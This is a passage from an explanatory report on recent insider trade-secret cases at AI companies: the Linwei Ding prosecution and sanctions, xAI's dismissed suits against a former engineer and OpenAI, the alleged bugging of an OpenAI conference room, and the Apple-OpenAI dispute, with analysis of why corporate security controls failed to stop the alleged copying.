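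Ding's later conduct is weak evidence that he had been planning to work with the state since May 2022. Boome was right that people seldom write down why they are stealing something, and that juries often have to infer a motive from what someone does afterwards. But prosecutors had Ding's messages with the recruiter and with Rongshu's chairman, covering much of the period in which he made the uploads, and some sign of such a plan should have appeared there. The published accounts of those messages describe private employers, private investors and a plan to buy chips. The argument is a little stronger for April 2023, when Ding was trying to build a computing business, but he was still pitching it to private investors.

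Prosecutors also argued that Ding committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his laptop. By then he was dealing with state bodies, so he would have had the intent at the time of the theft. In May, prosecutor Roland Chang called the uploads and downloads "two separate instances of the same crime", but in June Priedeman described them as one continuing course of conduct.

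Chhabria was unconvinced. He said that each upload could be a separate theft because each contained different information, but that in December Ding had only moved what he had already stolen to a different medium. He also told prosecutors they had not asked the jury to find a theft in December. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial, Courthouse News reported.

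The wording of the charges gave prosecutors some support. It accused Ding of unlawfully downloading and possessing secrets as well as taking them, so on that wording alone a download in December might qualify. But prosecutors had ended the period covered by every count on 17 April 2023, almost eight months before the downloads. They had also built the theft case around the uploads, so a jury that convicted Ding of espionage over the downloads would have relied on an act that prosecutors had not presented as a theft.

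On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. The judge wrote that no evidence at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to hand secrets to anyone in the government. In a passage MLex quoted, the judge wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

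That last remark is about more than timing. Ding told the founder of MiraclePlus, the incubator, in a message that Lingang would put 10 million yuan into Zhisuan if the founder also took part. Lingang, a state-owned company, would then have been paying Ding. But investors and customers usually expect something in return, and in 2025 Chhabria had accepted that a plan to provide services to government bodies could show an intent to benefit them. The two rulings are compatible, because in 2025 he had to assume that the allegations were true and in 2026 he was judging the evidence. But if Ding had stolen the documents in November 2023, it would have been much harder to decide whether selling to the state counts as benefiting it.

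Ding's incompetence may have helped him too. Chhabria described the conduct he saw in the trial evidence as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), lawyers in private practice, also point to this in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, and write that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof of intent to benefit a foreign government. Ding kept changing his plans, which makes it harder to believe that he pursued the same scheme for 18 months.

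Ding stands convicted of seven counts of trade-secret theft, but the judge acquitted him of economic espionage, so it is wrong to call him a convicted spy. Part of the confusion comes from January, when an FBI official hailed the verdict as the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges". That was accurate until the judge's acquittal less than seven months later. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described him as convicted of economic espionage in October. Calling him a spy would have been misleading even in January, because prosecutors never had to prove that he worked for the Chinese government.

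### A sentence of just under a year

Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the recommended range depends heavily on the financial loss a defendant caused or intended. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he intended any loss, so the range should be zero to six months. They asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They cited Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company started, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

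On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay just over $189,000 in restitution. The prison term was about twice the top of the range the defence had proposed, but shorter than the 18 months Anthony Levandowski received in 2020 after pleading guilty to stealing a single Google document.

Miller puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), which draws on Reuters, puts it at $25,000. One of them probably added or dropped a zero by mistake. Both figures are well below the $250,000 maximum for a single theft count.

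### Sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October, seven weeks after the sentencing, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding. They were Zhisuan, two MiraclePlus venture funds, the company that manages MiraclePlus and an affiliated partnership, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

The restrictions bar Americans from investing in these entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, but they don't ban all dealings with them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reported that, until 19 January 2027, the government will allow certain transactions needed to wind down existing business. The restrictions could still be costly for a venture firm that might want American money.

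The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to sanction foreign people and companies that he identifies as having knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. It also covers those who gave significant support to such a theft, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023). The executive branch does not have to prove its finding to a jury. The government had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

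The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft on or after 5 January 2023. That date excludes the nearly 600 documents Ding uploaded in the summer of 2022. The later uploads qualify, but they ended on 2 May 2023. Prosecutors said Ding had founded Zhisuan by a date several weeks after that, and it was legally registered five months after the uploads ended, so it is easier to argue that Zhisuan benefited from the theft than that it took part. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding opened the documents after uploading them, so even that argument requires a broad definition of benefit, such as one that includes Ding using his access to Google's technology to attract investors.

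The case against MiraclePlus is less clear. It normally invested $300,000 for 7 percent of a start-up, and it took that share of Zhisuan in November 2023, after Ding had finished the uploads. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that Ding had deceived the incubator with a fake reference and a demonstration of Google's product. The State Department may have other evidence of what MiraclePlus knew, but the sanctions are not a court finding against MiraclePlus or Zhisuan.

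China's commerce ministry declared its "firm opposition" the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures." It said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### Both sides appeal

The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, according to the Associated Press story *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (ABC News, 2026). Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Both appeals were pending in late October 2026.

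On the espionage counts, the appeals judges will ask whether any reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence at trial. They must resolve doubts about the evidence in favour of the verdict, which gives prosecutors a better chance than Chhabria's ruling might suggest. Prosecutors still have to connect the uploads of 2022 and early 2023 to an intention that the evidence shows only from late 2023. If they succeed, Ding would face a new sentencing. If Ding wins his own appeal, he could get a new trial or an acquittal on the theft counts, depending on the error the court finds.

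## What did xAI allege about its departing engineers, and did the claims hold up?

A jury examined the accusations against Linwei Ding, but those that Elon Musk's company xAI, the maker of Grok, has made against its former engineers have been tested much less. xAI filed two civil suits in 2025. The first accused Xuechen Li, one of its earliest engineers, of copying confidential files shortly before he was due to join OpenAI. The second accused OpenAI of recruiting eight xAI employees, including Li, to obtain its secrets. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco presided over both. She issued a restraining order against Li within a week, but dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 and then dismissed it permanently in June.

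### Li's last week at xAI

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), and received a doctorate in computer science from Stanford the same year. He helped develop and train Grok, and his job gave him access to components across all the company's technology. He signed a confidentiality agreement on his first day.

In the summer of 2025 xAI helped Li sell some of his shares in the company. On 23 July he received more than $4.7 million from the first sale. He asked to sell more, and xAI agreed because it wanted to keep him. On 25 July he received $2.2 million from the second sale.

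xAI alleges that on the same day Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. It says he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on 28 July. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all company documents. He was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August.

The complaint is vague about what Li allegedly took, describing it mainly as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features better than ChatGPT's. By the first hearing, the accusation was that he had stolen the "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). xAI listed model weights among its trade secrets but did not specifically accuse Li of copying any. It estimated that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years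 of engineering, but no court has tested that estimate.

xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from security software designed to detect and prevent exfiltration. The detection lag was therefore 17 days, compared with 587 in Ding's case. Li had been gone for ten days by then, and was eight days from starting at OpenAI. His deletions evidently did not reach the security software's records.

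### What Li admitted and what he disputes

xAI sent Li a letter that day demanding the files back. He hired a criminal defence lawyer and met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August. According to the complaint, he admitted at these meetings, and in a handwritten statement, that he had intentionally taken the files and tried to cover his tracks.

On 18 August he signed an agreement allowing investigators to copy his devices and accounts. xAI says he left out the password for the most important account, which he had changed after receiving the letter a week earlier, and did not disclose several other accounts. His lawyer replied that he did not remember them. xAI sued ten days later.

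Only xAI's account of these meetings is public. But Li's own lawyer was present, which makes it less likely that Li misunderstood what he was admitting, and a written statement is harder to misreport than a conversation. An admission that he took files does not establish whether they were trade secrets.

The day before xAI sued, the FBI searched Li and his home, car and hotel room, according to his court filings as described in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Agents seized three phones, several computers and a flash drive. The authorities told Li he was the subject of a federal criminal investigation.

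At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that Lin would issue a temporary restraining order. She found that xAI's evidence met the standard for one, but the concession meant this finding faced little opposition. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that investigators could find and delete xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed that all its information was gone, the order also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing it with their staff. OpenAI withdrew its offer.

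Li objected to parts of the order under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. His lawyers argued that listing where he had stored xAI's data would give prosecutors evidence that he had possessed and moved it. On 9 September Lin ruled that Li had to attend a deposition, where xAI's lawyers could question him under oath, but could refuse to answer individual questions. In a civil case, however, the court may infer from a refusal that the answer would have hurt him.

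Li has therefore mainly disputed what xAI can make him reveal. By late September, he had not responded to the allegations themselves, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). Lin scheduled a December 2025 hearing on whether to replace the restraining order with a longer-lasting injunction. Bloomberg Law's summary of the dispute in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) mentioned no judgment against Li and no criminal charge, so both matters were probably still open in June 2026.

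### Eight departures

xAI said it discovered what it called a campaign by OpenAI while investigating Li. In its suit of 24 September 2025, it accused OpenAI of a "hiring spree" aimed at its secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). The table sets out the main allegations. Those about the first three employees come mostly from xAI's first complaint, as summarised in OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike Allegations* (2025), and the rest from Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

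| Employee | What xAI said they took | How | Evidence xAI offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Source code | Uploaded it to a personal cloud account, then downloaded it to his own laptop | Security logs, his admissions, and messages with an OpenAI recruiter |
| Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer | Source code and other files, including a recording of a meeting where Musk discussed company plans | Sent them from his work laptop to a personal device with AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless transfer | Messages with the same recruiter, and the timing of his job offer |
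| A senior finance executive | No specific files | None alleged | His access to data-centre plans, his new data-centre job at OpenAI, and his refusal to sign a leaving certificate |
| Two employees | Work chats | Kept them on personal devices | Their admission that they kept the chats and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party |
| One employee | Nothing | Tried and failed to open an internal document about data centres after joining OpenAI | The failed attempt |
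| Two employees | Nothing | None alleged | Their moves to OpenAI |

The evidence that Li copied code is fairly strong, but the evidence connecting the copying to OpenAI is much weaker. On 24 July the recruiter told Li over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she was sending him a link. xAI believed the link led to cloud storage, and Li allegedly uploaded the code the next day. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) reproduced the recruiter's emails and said the link led to documents about pay and benefits, in a folder where Li could not upload anything. xAI itself alleged that Li uploaded the code to his own account, not to the recruiter's link.

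The use of Signal also has an innocent explanation, since a job candidate has good reason to keep the conversation from his current employer.

xAI alleged that Fraiture copied its code on 31 July, after accepting OpenAI's offer, and kept it for at least a few weeks. But it also alleged that he deleted the code while on garden leave, when he was still employed by xAI but no longer working. He started at OpenAI on 2 September. On xAI's own account, then, he no longer had the code when he began his new job.

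The finance executive's case is even less clear. xAI claimed that he had called its data-centre operations its "secret sauce". OpenAI replied that he had been talking about the team. OpenAI also said that he left xAI because he refused to take part in unlawful activity he saw there, and that he had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks later. He has filed his own arbitration claim against xAI. No court has ruled on either account.

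### Why OpenAI was not liable for what the employees took

A company that hires someone who stole trade secrets can be liable if it acquires or uses the secrets when it knows, or has reason to know, that the employee had no right to share them. It can also be liable if it induced the employee to take them. If the employee uses them at the new job, the company can be responsible because the employee did so at work.

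On 24 February 2026 Lin ruled that xAI had not adequately alleged any of these. The allegations, taken as true, had to make wrongdoing plausible, not just possible. Lin accepted for this purpose that several employees had taken confidential information at about the same time, and that two of them had been in touch with the same recruiter over an encrypted app. But allegations about OpenAI's own conduct were "notably absent".

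The suspicious timing made it reasonable for xAI to suspect coordination, but it could also have arisen without any. Engineers changing jobs may take files for their own reasons, such as wanting examples of their work or hoping to impress a new boss. They would do so at about the time they were negotiating with a recruiter, whether or not the recruiter encouraged them. When one competitor hires several people in the same summer, several such cases could occur together.

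xAI's allegation that OpenAI had used generous compensation to entice Li and Fraiture to steal did not help its case much either. OpenAI pointed out that xAI had itself offered both men millions of dollars in cash and shares to stay, so any competitor would have needed to make a large offer.

xAI also had to show that someone used the secrets at OpenAI. Li never worked there. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, points out that xAI had partly brought this on itself. Its restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, which protected its code but also removed any basis for arguing that he had used the code there. Fraiture did join, but xAI did not adequately allege that he used the files at OpenAI.

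Some US courts let a former employer argue that an employee moving to a very similar job will inevitably use its secrets. California courts reject this theory because it could turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors, which the state does not allow. Lin wrote that possessing trade secrets is not enough for misappropriation. She reasoned that companies would otherwise risk a lawsuit whenever they hired someone who had improperly kept files from a previous job, even if nobody at the new company saw them.

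In July 2025, Lin had allowed a similar claim to proceed in the freight company Flexport's suit against a start-up called Freightmate AI. According to OpenAI's motion, Flexport alleged that a former employee still had its secrets and that the start-up had launched a product with functions similar to those of the stolen code. xAI made no comparable allegation that its code was in an OpenAI product.

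xAI would have struggled to find such evidence from the outside. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a court inferred that a competitor had used stolen code because it demonstrated advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after an employee left the plaintiff. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. Beck Reed Riden notes that this argument is harder to make about AI developers, which release models with new capabilities all the time. A sudden improvement in ChatGPT could come from stolen training code or from OpenAI's own research, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

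The best evidence would be inside OpenAI. A plaintiff normally sees it only during discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and a case that the judge dismisses early may never reach that stage. A company that used stolen code carefully could therefore escape liability because its victim cannot see enough to make a plausible accusation.

This is a weakness in the law's protection of AI secrets, but xAI was better placed than most plaintiffs. It had its own logs and Li's statement. Lin had also allowed xAI to start gathering evidence from third parties in the case against Li on 9 September 2025, two weeks before it sued OpenAI. After the February dismissal, xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate further. Lin refused, saying that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

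### Is it inducement to ask about past work?

xAI filed a revised complaint in March. It focused on Li and the finance executive, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim* (2026), and relied especially on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

xAI argued that OpenAI had a motive to seek its secrets. It had released Grok 4 in July 2025, and claimed that OpenAI knew its own forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning. It also said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and in other work done after a model's initial training. Li understood both, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

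On 15 June Lin dismissed the revised complaint too. She wrote that xAI was essentially treating a question about a candidate's previous work as encouragement to reveal secrets, according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). Employers routinely ask candidates what they have worked on, and she said a ruling for xAI could make them liable whenever they asked.

A motive does not change this, because a company that is behind in reinforcement learning has an obvious lawful reason to hire people who are good at it and ask about their experience. OpenAI had also argued that an interviewer may not know which details a candidate's old employer considers confidential. The candidate knows or should know which details these are, and has promised not to reveal them.

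Secrets could still plausibly leak through interviews, because an engineer could pass on a good deal from memory in an hour without leaving any trace in a log. If an interviewer asked for the exact settings behind an unreleased model, it would be much easier to infer that the hiring company wanted secrets. After the first dismissal, Tishler suggested that xAI needed something like a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential material, a job offer that depended on it, or signs of xAI's information in OpenAI's products or systems. The allegation that Li gave a presentation about his work does not fit any of these examples.

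This time Lin dismissed the claims with prejudice. She said another attempt to amend them would be "futile" (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI beats xAI trade secret suit*).

### What the rulings leave open

OpenAI says it never acquired any xAI secrets and does not want them. In its answer to the lawsuit, it said it requires new employees to agree not to bring confidential information from previous employers. It also said that before xAI sued, OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly asked xAI what information was missing so that OpenAI could check for it, and that xAI did not reply.

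The dismissals mean OpenAI is not liable on these claims, but they do not establish that everything OpenAI said is true. Lin was judging whether xAI's complaint was legally sufficient, so she did not have to decide what had happened. For example, OpenAI denied in October 2025 that Li had given the interview presentation xAI described. Lin could rule for OpenAI without resolving this, because the presentation would not have made the company liable even if it had taken place.

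The rulings don't clear the engineers either. Lin wrote in February that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", though OpenAI was the only defendant in that suit. The dismissals are therefore not evidence that no code left xAI. They also don't explain why xAI's systems would have allowed an engineer to upload its code.

It is unclear whether xAI appealed. In July 2026, Law360's case-tracking page, *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), showed no report of an appeal, and its latest item was the June dismissal. This is weak evidence that it didn't, because a losing party normally has 30 days to file and the press may not cover an appeal straight away.

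### The controls xAI described in court

To sue over trade secrets, xAI had to say how it protected them. It described some controls in its complaint against Li and more in an amended complaint against OpenAI, which Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* summarises. The table compares these controls with the alleged copying.

| Control | What the alleged copying says about it |
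|---|---|
| Only a small group of engineers and executives could open Grok's code | Li was in that group. If he copied the entire code base, nobody had divided it in a way that limited what he could take. |
| Multi-factor authentication for cloud storage | It was no obstacle to Li, who had legitimate access. |
| Limits on transfers to outside systems | They did not prevent Li's upload or Fraiture's AirDrop transfer. |
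| Monitoring of unusual downloads, and software to detect and prevent exfiltration | The software recorded Li's upload but did not stop it, and xAI noticed the record 17 days later. |
| Encrypted disks and regular updates on work devices | These protect against lost laptops and hackers, and don't affect someone who has logged in normally. |
| Background checks and security training | Neither prevented the copying. Li allegedly hid what he did, which suggests he knew it was forbidden. |
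| A security team, a written policy and recognised security standards | These show that xAI had organised its security, but not which transfers it blocked. |
| Confidentiality agreements and leaving certificates | Li signed both, and allegedly broke both. |

The limit on outside transfers is the most puzzling of these. xAI has not publicly explained why the limit did not block the upload. It may have covered only some websites or employees, or xAI may have set the software to log transfers without blocking them. Li may also have evaded it by renaming and compressing the files, since a program that searches for source code by file name or content can miss code inside an archive. But disguising the files this way would not explain why a large upload to a personal account, from one of the few laptops with access to Grok's code, did not raise an immediate alarm.

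Fraiture allegedly used AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby devices. Because the files never cross the company's network, software at the network's edge cannot detect the transfer. xAI would have needed to monitor AirDrop on work laptops or disable it, which ordinary management tools for Apple computers can do.

xAI was also slow to look at the records it had. Li resigned on 28 July, three days after the alleged upload, with another four days to go until he left. A search of his recent transfers at that point could have found the upload while he was still an employee. Instead, xAI says it relied on his leaving certificate and let him go "without any further investigation". It had a reason to emphasise this, because it was also suing Li for fraud and had to show that his false statements had deceived it. Still, it was a remarkable amount of trust to place in a form signed by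 someone who had access to all of its technology. Google made a similar mistake when it closed its first inquiry into Ding after he signed an affidavit.

OpenAI accused xAI of having a "casual attitude" to its own secrets. It said xAI had employees use messaging apps on their personal devices for work, and in some cases kept sending company information to those devices after the employees had left the company and tried to leave the chats. OpenAI had an interest in making xAI look careless, but part of its account fits xAI's own allegation that two of the eight employees kept work chats on personal devices. xAI's controls on work laptops could not have prevented that, because the chats were already on the employees' own devices.

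## What do the other insider cases at AI companies show?

Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files to a personal account, and xAI says Xuechen Li did the same with its code. In October 2026 federal prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of trying to capture executives' conversations with a recorder hidden in a room where they met. The other recent cases involve consumer devices, phone chips and data-centre paperwork. The known leaks of model weights came from people outside the companies that trained the models.

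### A recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident, worked at Meta and then a start-up before OpenAI hired him in July 2025, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder in a San Francisco conference room used by executives. Someone had plugged it into the television's rear USB port and hidden it in toilet paper. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend those meetings.

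The table gives the sequence of events that prosecutors allege. Most of it comes from the criminal complaint, as described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), and the rest comes from later court filings.

| Date in 2026 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, calendars, and where executives and outside partners usually meet |
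| Throughout September | Someone records dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, and investigators later find the recordings on Alfozan's personal computer |
| 24 to 30 September | A chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife asks how to build, test, disguise and remotely operate a recorder |
| About 28 September | Alfozan installs the recorder |
| About 30 September | OpenAI staff find it |
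| 5 October | A camera films Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. Security staff open a bag he left in another room and find his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him |
| 12 October | He was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket |

A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the footage of 5 October shows Alfozan planting the device. This must be a mistake, because OpenAI had found the device five days earlier. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when the recorder was planted, and that OpenAI added one afterwards. Prosecutors therefore have no film of the installation and have to rely on other evidence that Alfozan was responsible.

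As alleged, that evidence looks fairly strong. On 27 and 28 September, before anyone at OpenAI had found the recorder, someone using the wife's chatbot account allegedly asked about that device and gave its MAC address, a number that identifies hardware on a network. That person had probably handled the recorder. Prosecutors say the account shared several identifiers with Alfozan's, though his lawyers could argue about who was using it. They would have more trouble explaining the second recorder, which was in a bag with his wallet.

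No jury has heard the case, and Alfozan is presumed innocent. One of his lawyers, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character" and that the defence would investigate what happened and who was responsible.

### What OpenAI's controls caught

OpenAI found the recorder about two days after an employee planted it. xAI took 17 days to notice Li's alleged upload, and Google took 587 days to find Ding's. It is unclear what led OpenAI's staff to look behind the television. The company said it used its own AI models to understand the device and trace it to the employee. It reported him to the FBI and fired him.

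However, the whole scheme may have gone unnoticed for much longer than two days. The recorder was in place only for the last few days of September, but prosecutors say the recordings on Alfozan's computer came from throughout the month. If so, most of them must have come from another device, such as a phone or the second recorder, and OpenAI failed to notice the recording for up to four weeks.

Prosecutors say many of those recordings are of meetings Alfozan had no authority to attend and did not attend, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They also say at least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. Some of the recordings could be of meetings he attended. Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in,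 but California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation.

Data loss prevention software would have been of little use here, because a recorder can draw power from a television and store the sound on its own memory card. The chatbot prompts mentioned "live listening", which suggests a wireless connection. A scan for unfamiliar devices might therefore have detected the recorder, but otherwise OpenAI depended on physical security.

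Alfozan entered the room on 5 October even though it was off limits to him. He may have found the door unlocked, or OpenAI may have let him in to see what he would do, since it had already set up a camera. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him near the room about six times in September. Like Google's logs, this footage was useful mainly once someone had a reason to look at it.

His questions to the workplace tool also left a record. Employees often ask where meetings are, so a question about a room's capacity would hardly seem suspicious. Asking where the leadership meets outside partners is more unusual, but alerts for every such question would mostly flag new staff looking for their next meeting.

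OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. It also said it had evidence that he planned to put listening devices elsewhere in the building, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). A recorder could still capture information that no single file contains, such as executives' discussion of which research direction to abandon.

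### Is it a spy case?

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum prison term is five years, compared with ten for trade-secret theft. The charge is easier to prove in some ways, because prosecutors don't have to show that the conversations contained trade secrets, that OpenAI took reasonable measures to protect them, or that anyone was meant to profit. So a conviction would not establish that he stole trade secrets.

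The complaint against Alfozan does not allege spying, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) noted, although the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the FBI both presented his arrest as a matter of national security. In a later filing, prosecutors wrote that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. They added that more charges might follow.

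Most of the evidence about Saudi Arabia came up in arguments over bail. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had been in frequent contact with Alfozan over WhatsApp and was recruiting him for an AI project in the kingdom. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the US did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). The messages are decent evidence that he might leave the country, but much weaker evidence that he made the recordings for the Saudi government, since plenty of AI engineers receive job offers from abroad.

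His lawyers first asked for his release in mid-October. They said the one-way ticket to Riyadh meant little because 96 of his 138 airline bookings since January 2021 had been one-way, and they submitted 46 letters of support. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held until trial. Tse was troubled by an offer from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles to cover the entire bond, which he compared to a blank cheque.

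On 24 November the judge changed his mind and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan was to pay $500,000 and three long-standing friends would guarantee the rest, with no money from the Saudi government this time. He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

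The defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over, and that many of the recordings included discussions of what "may be trade secrets". Both statements can be true, because a recording can contain a trade secret without showing why someone made it, and a theft charge would depend on that purpose. In Ding's case, prosecutors had months of messages about job offers and start-ups to show what he wanted. So far, prosecutors have made public no comparable evidence of what Alfozan planned to do with the recordings.

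The day after Tse's ruling, prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release. They argued that he had as much reason to flee as when Tse first ordered him held. The court scheduled a 3 December hearing on their request, and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other's recruits

OpenAI is also in a dispute with Apple in which each company says a departing employee took its secrets to the other. The secrets concern consumer devices, not AI models, and include product images and manufacturing data. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone took model weights or training code. The case is still relevant to insider theft at AI developers because it tests how OpenAI handles staff who join from a competitor or leave for one.

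Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that former employees, including Chang Liu and Tang Tan (now OpenAI's chief hardware officer), had taken hardware secrets, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*. OpenAI disputes this. Apple has since said it has reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

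"Kept or used" covers very different conduct, so the number is less damning than it sounds. An engineer who still has an old drawing on a home computer has kept Apple's information, but that alone would not make OpenAI liable. xAI's suit failed because xAI could not connect what its engineers took to anything OpenAI had done.

On 13 October Judge Edward Davila, of the federal court in San Jose, gave Apple faster access to OpenAI's hiring and interview records and let it question Liu, Tan and another former Apple employee under oath sooner. xAI lost its case before it could examine OpenAI's records in this way. If OpenAI's interviewers asked candidates for Apple's secrets, the records might show it.

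The next day Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple a preliminary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI until the case is decided. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged trade secrets while the case continues, and the judge can enforce the agreement. Investigators will also copy the devices of 14 OpenAI staff who may hold Apple's data. Davila's remark suggests that he took Apple's evidence seriously, because a company normally has to show that it is likely to win to get a preliminary injunction. But because of the agreement, he did not have to rule on Apple's request, and the agreement is not an admission by OpenAI.

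**OpenAI's counter-allegation** concerns an unnamed employee who joined from Apple, stayed for six months and then returned to Apple. In a filing on 14 October, OpenAI said he sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased product to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight, Singapore time, on 2 June, his last day. OpenAI also said he had presented its product plans to senior people at Apple, including a vice-president for operations in Asia.

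Apple denies the claims. It said it has rules against new staff using confidential data from previous jobs, and that it had found no OpenAI files on its servers. In a letter of 12 October, its lawyers said the phone numbers OpenAI had cited did not match the employee's work number. The server search is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI alleges that the files went to personal accounts, and they may never have reached Apple's servers. If the employee described the product plans in a meeting, there may also be no file to find.

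OpenAI pointed to HomeView, a $299 smart display that Apple launched on 13 October, as a sign that Apple was pushing into AI products. This is poor evidence that Apple used anything the employee took. When he left OpenAI in June, a device that went on sale four months later would already have been mostly designed. In October, OpenAI asked for time to look into the matter before deciding whether to file a counterclaim.

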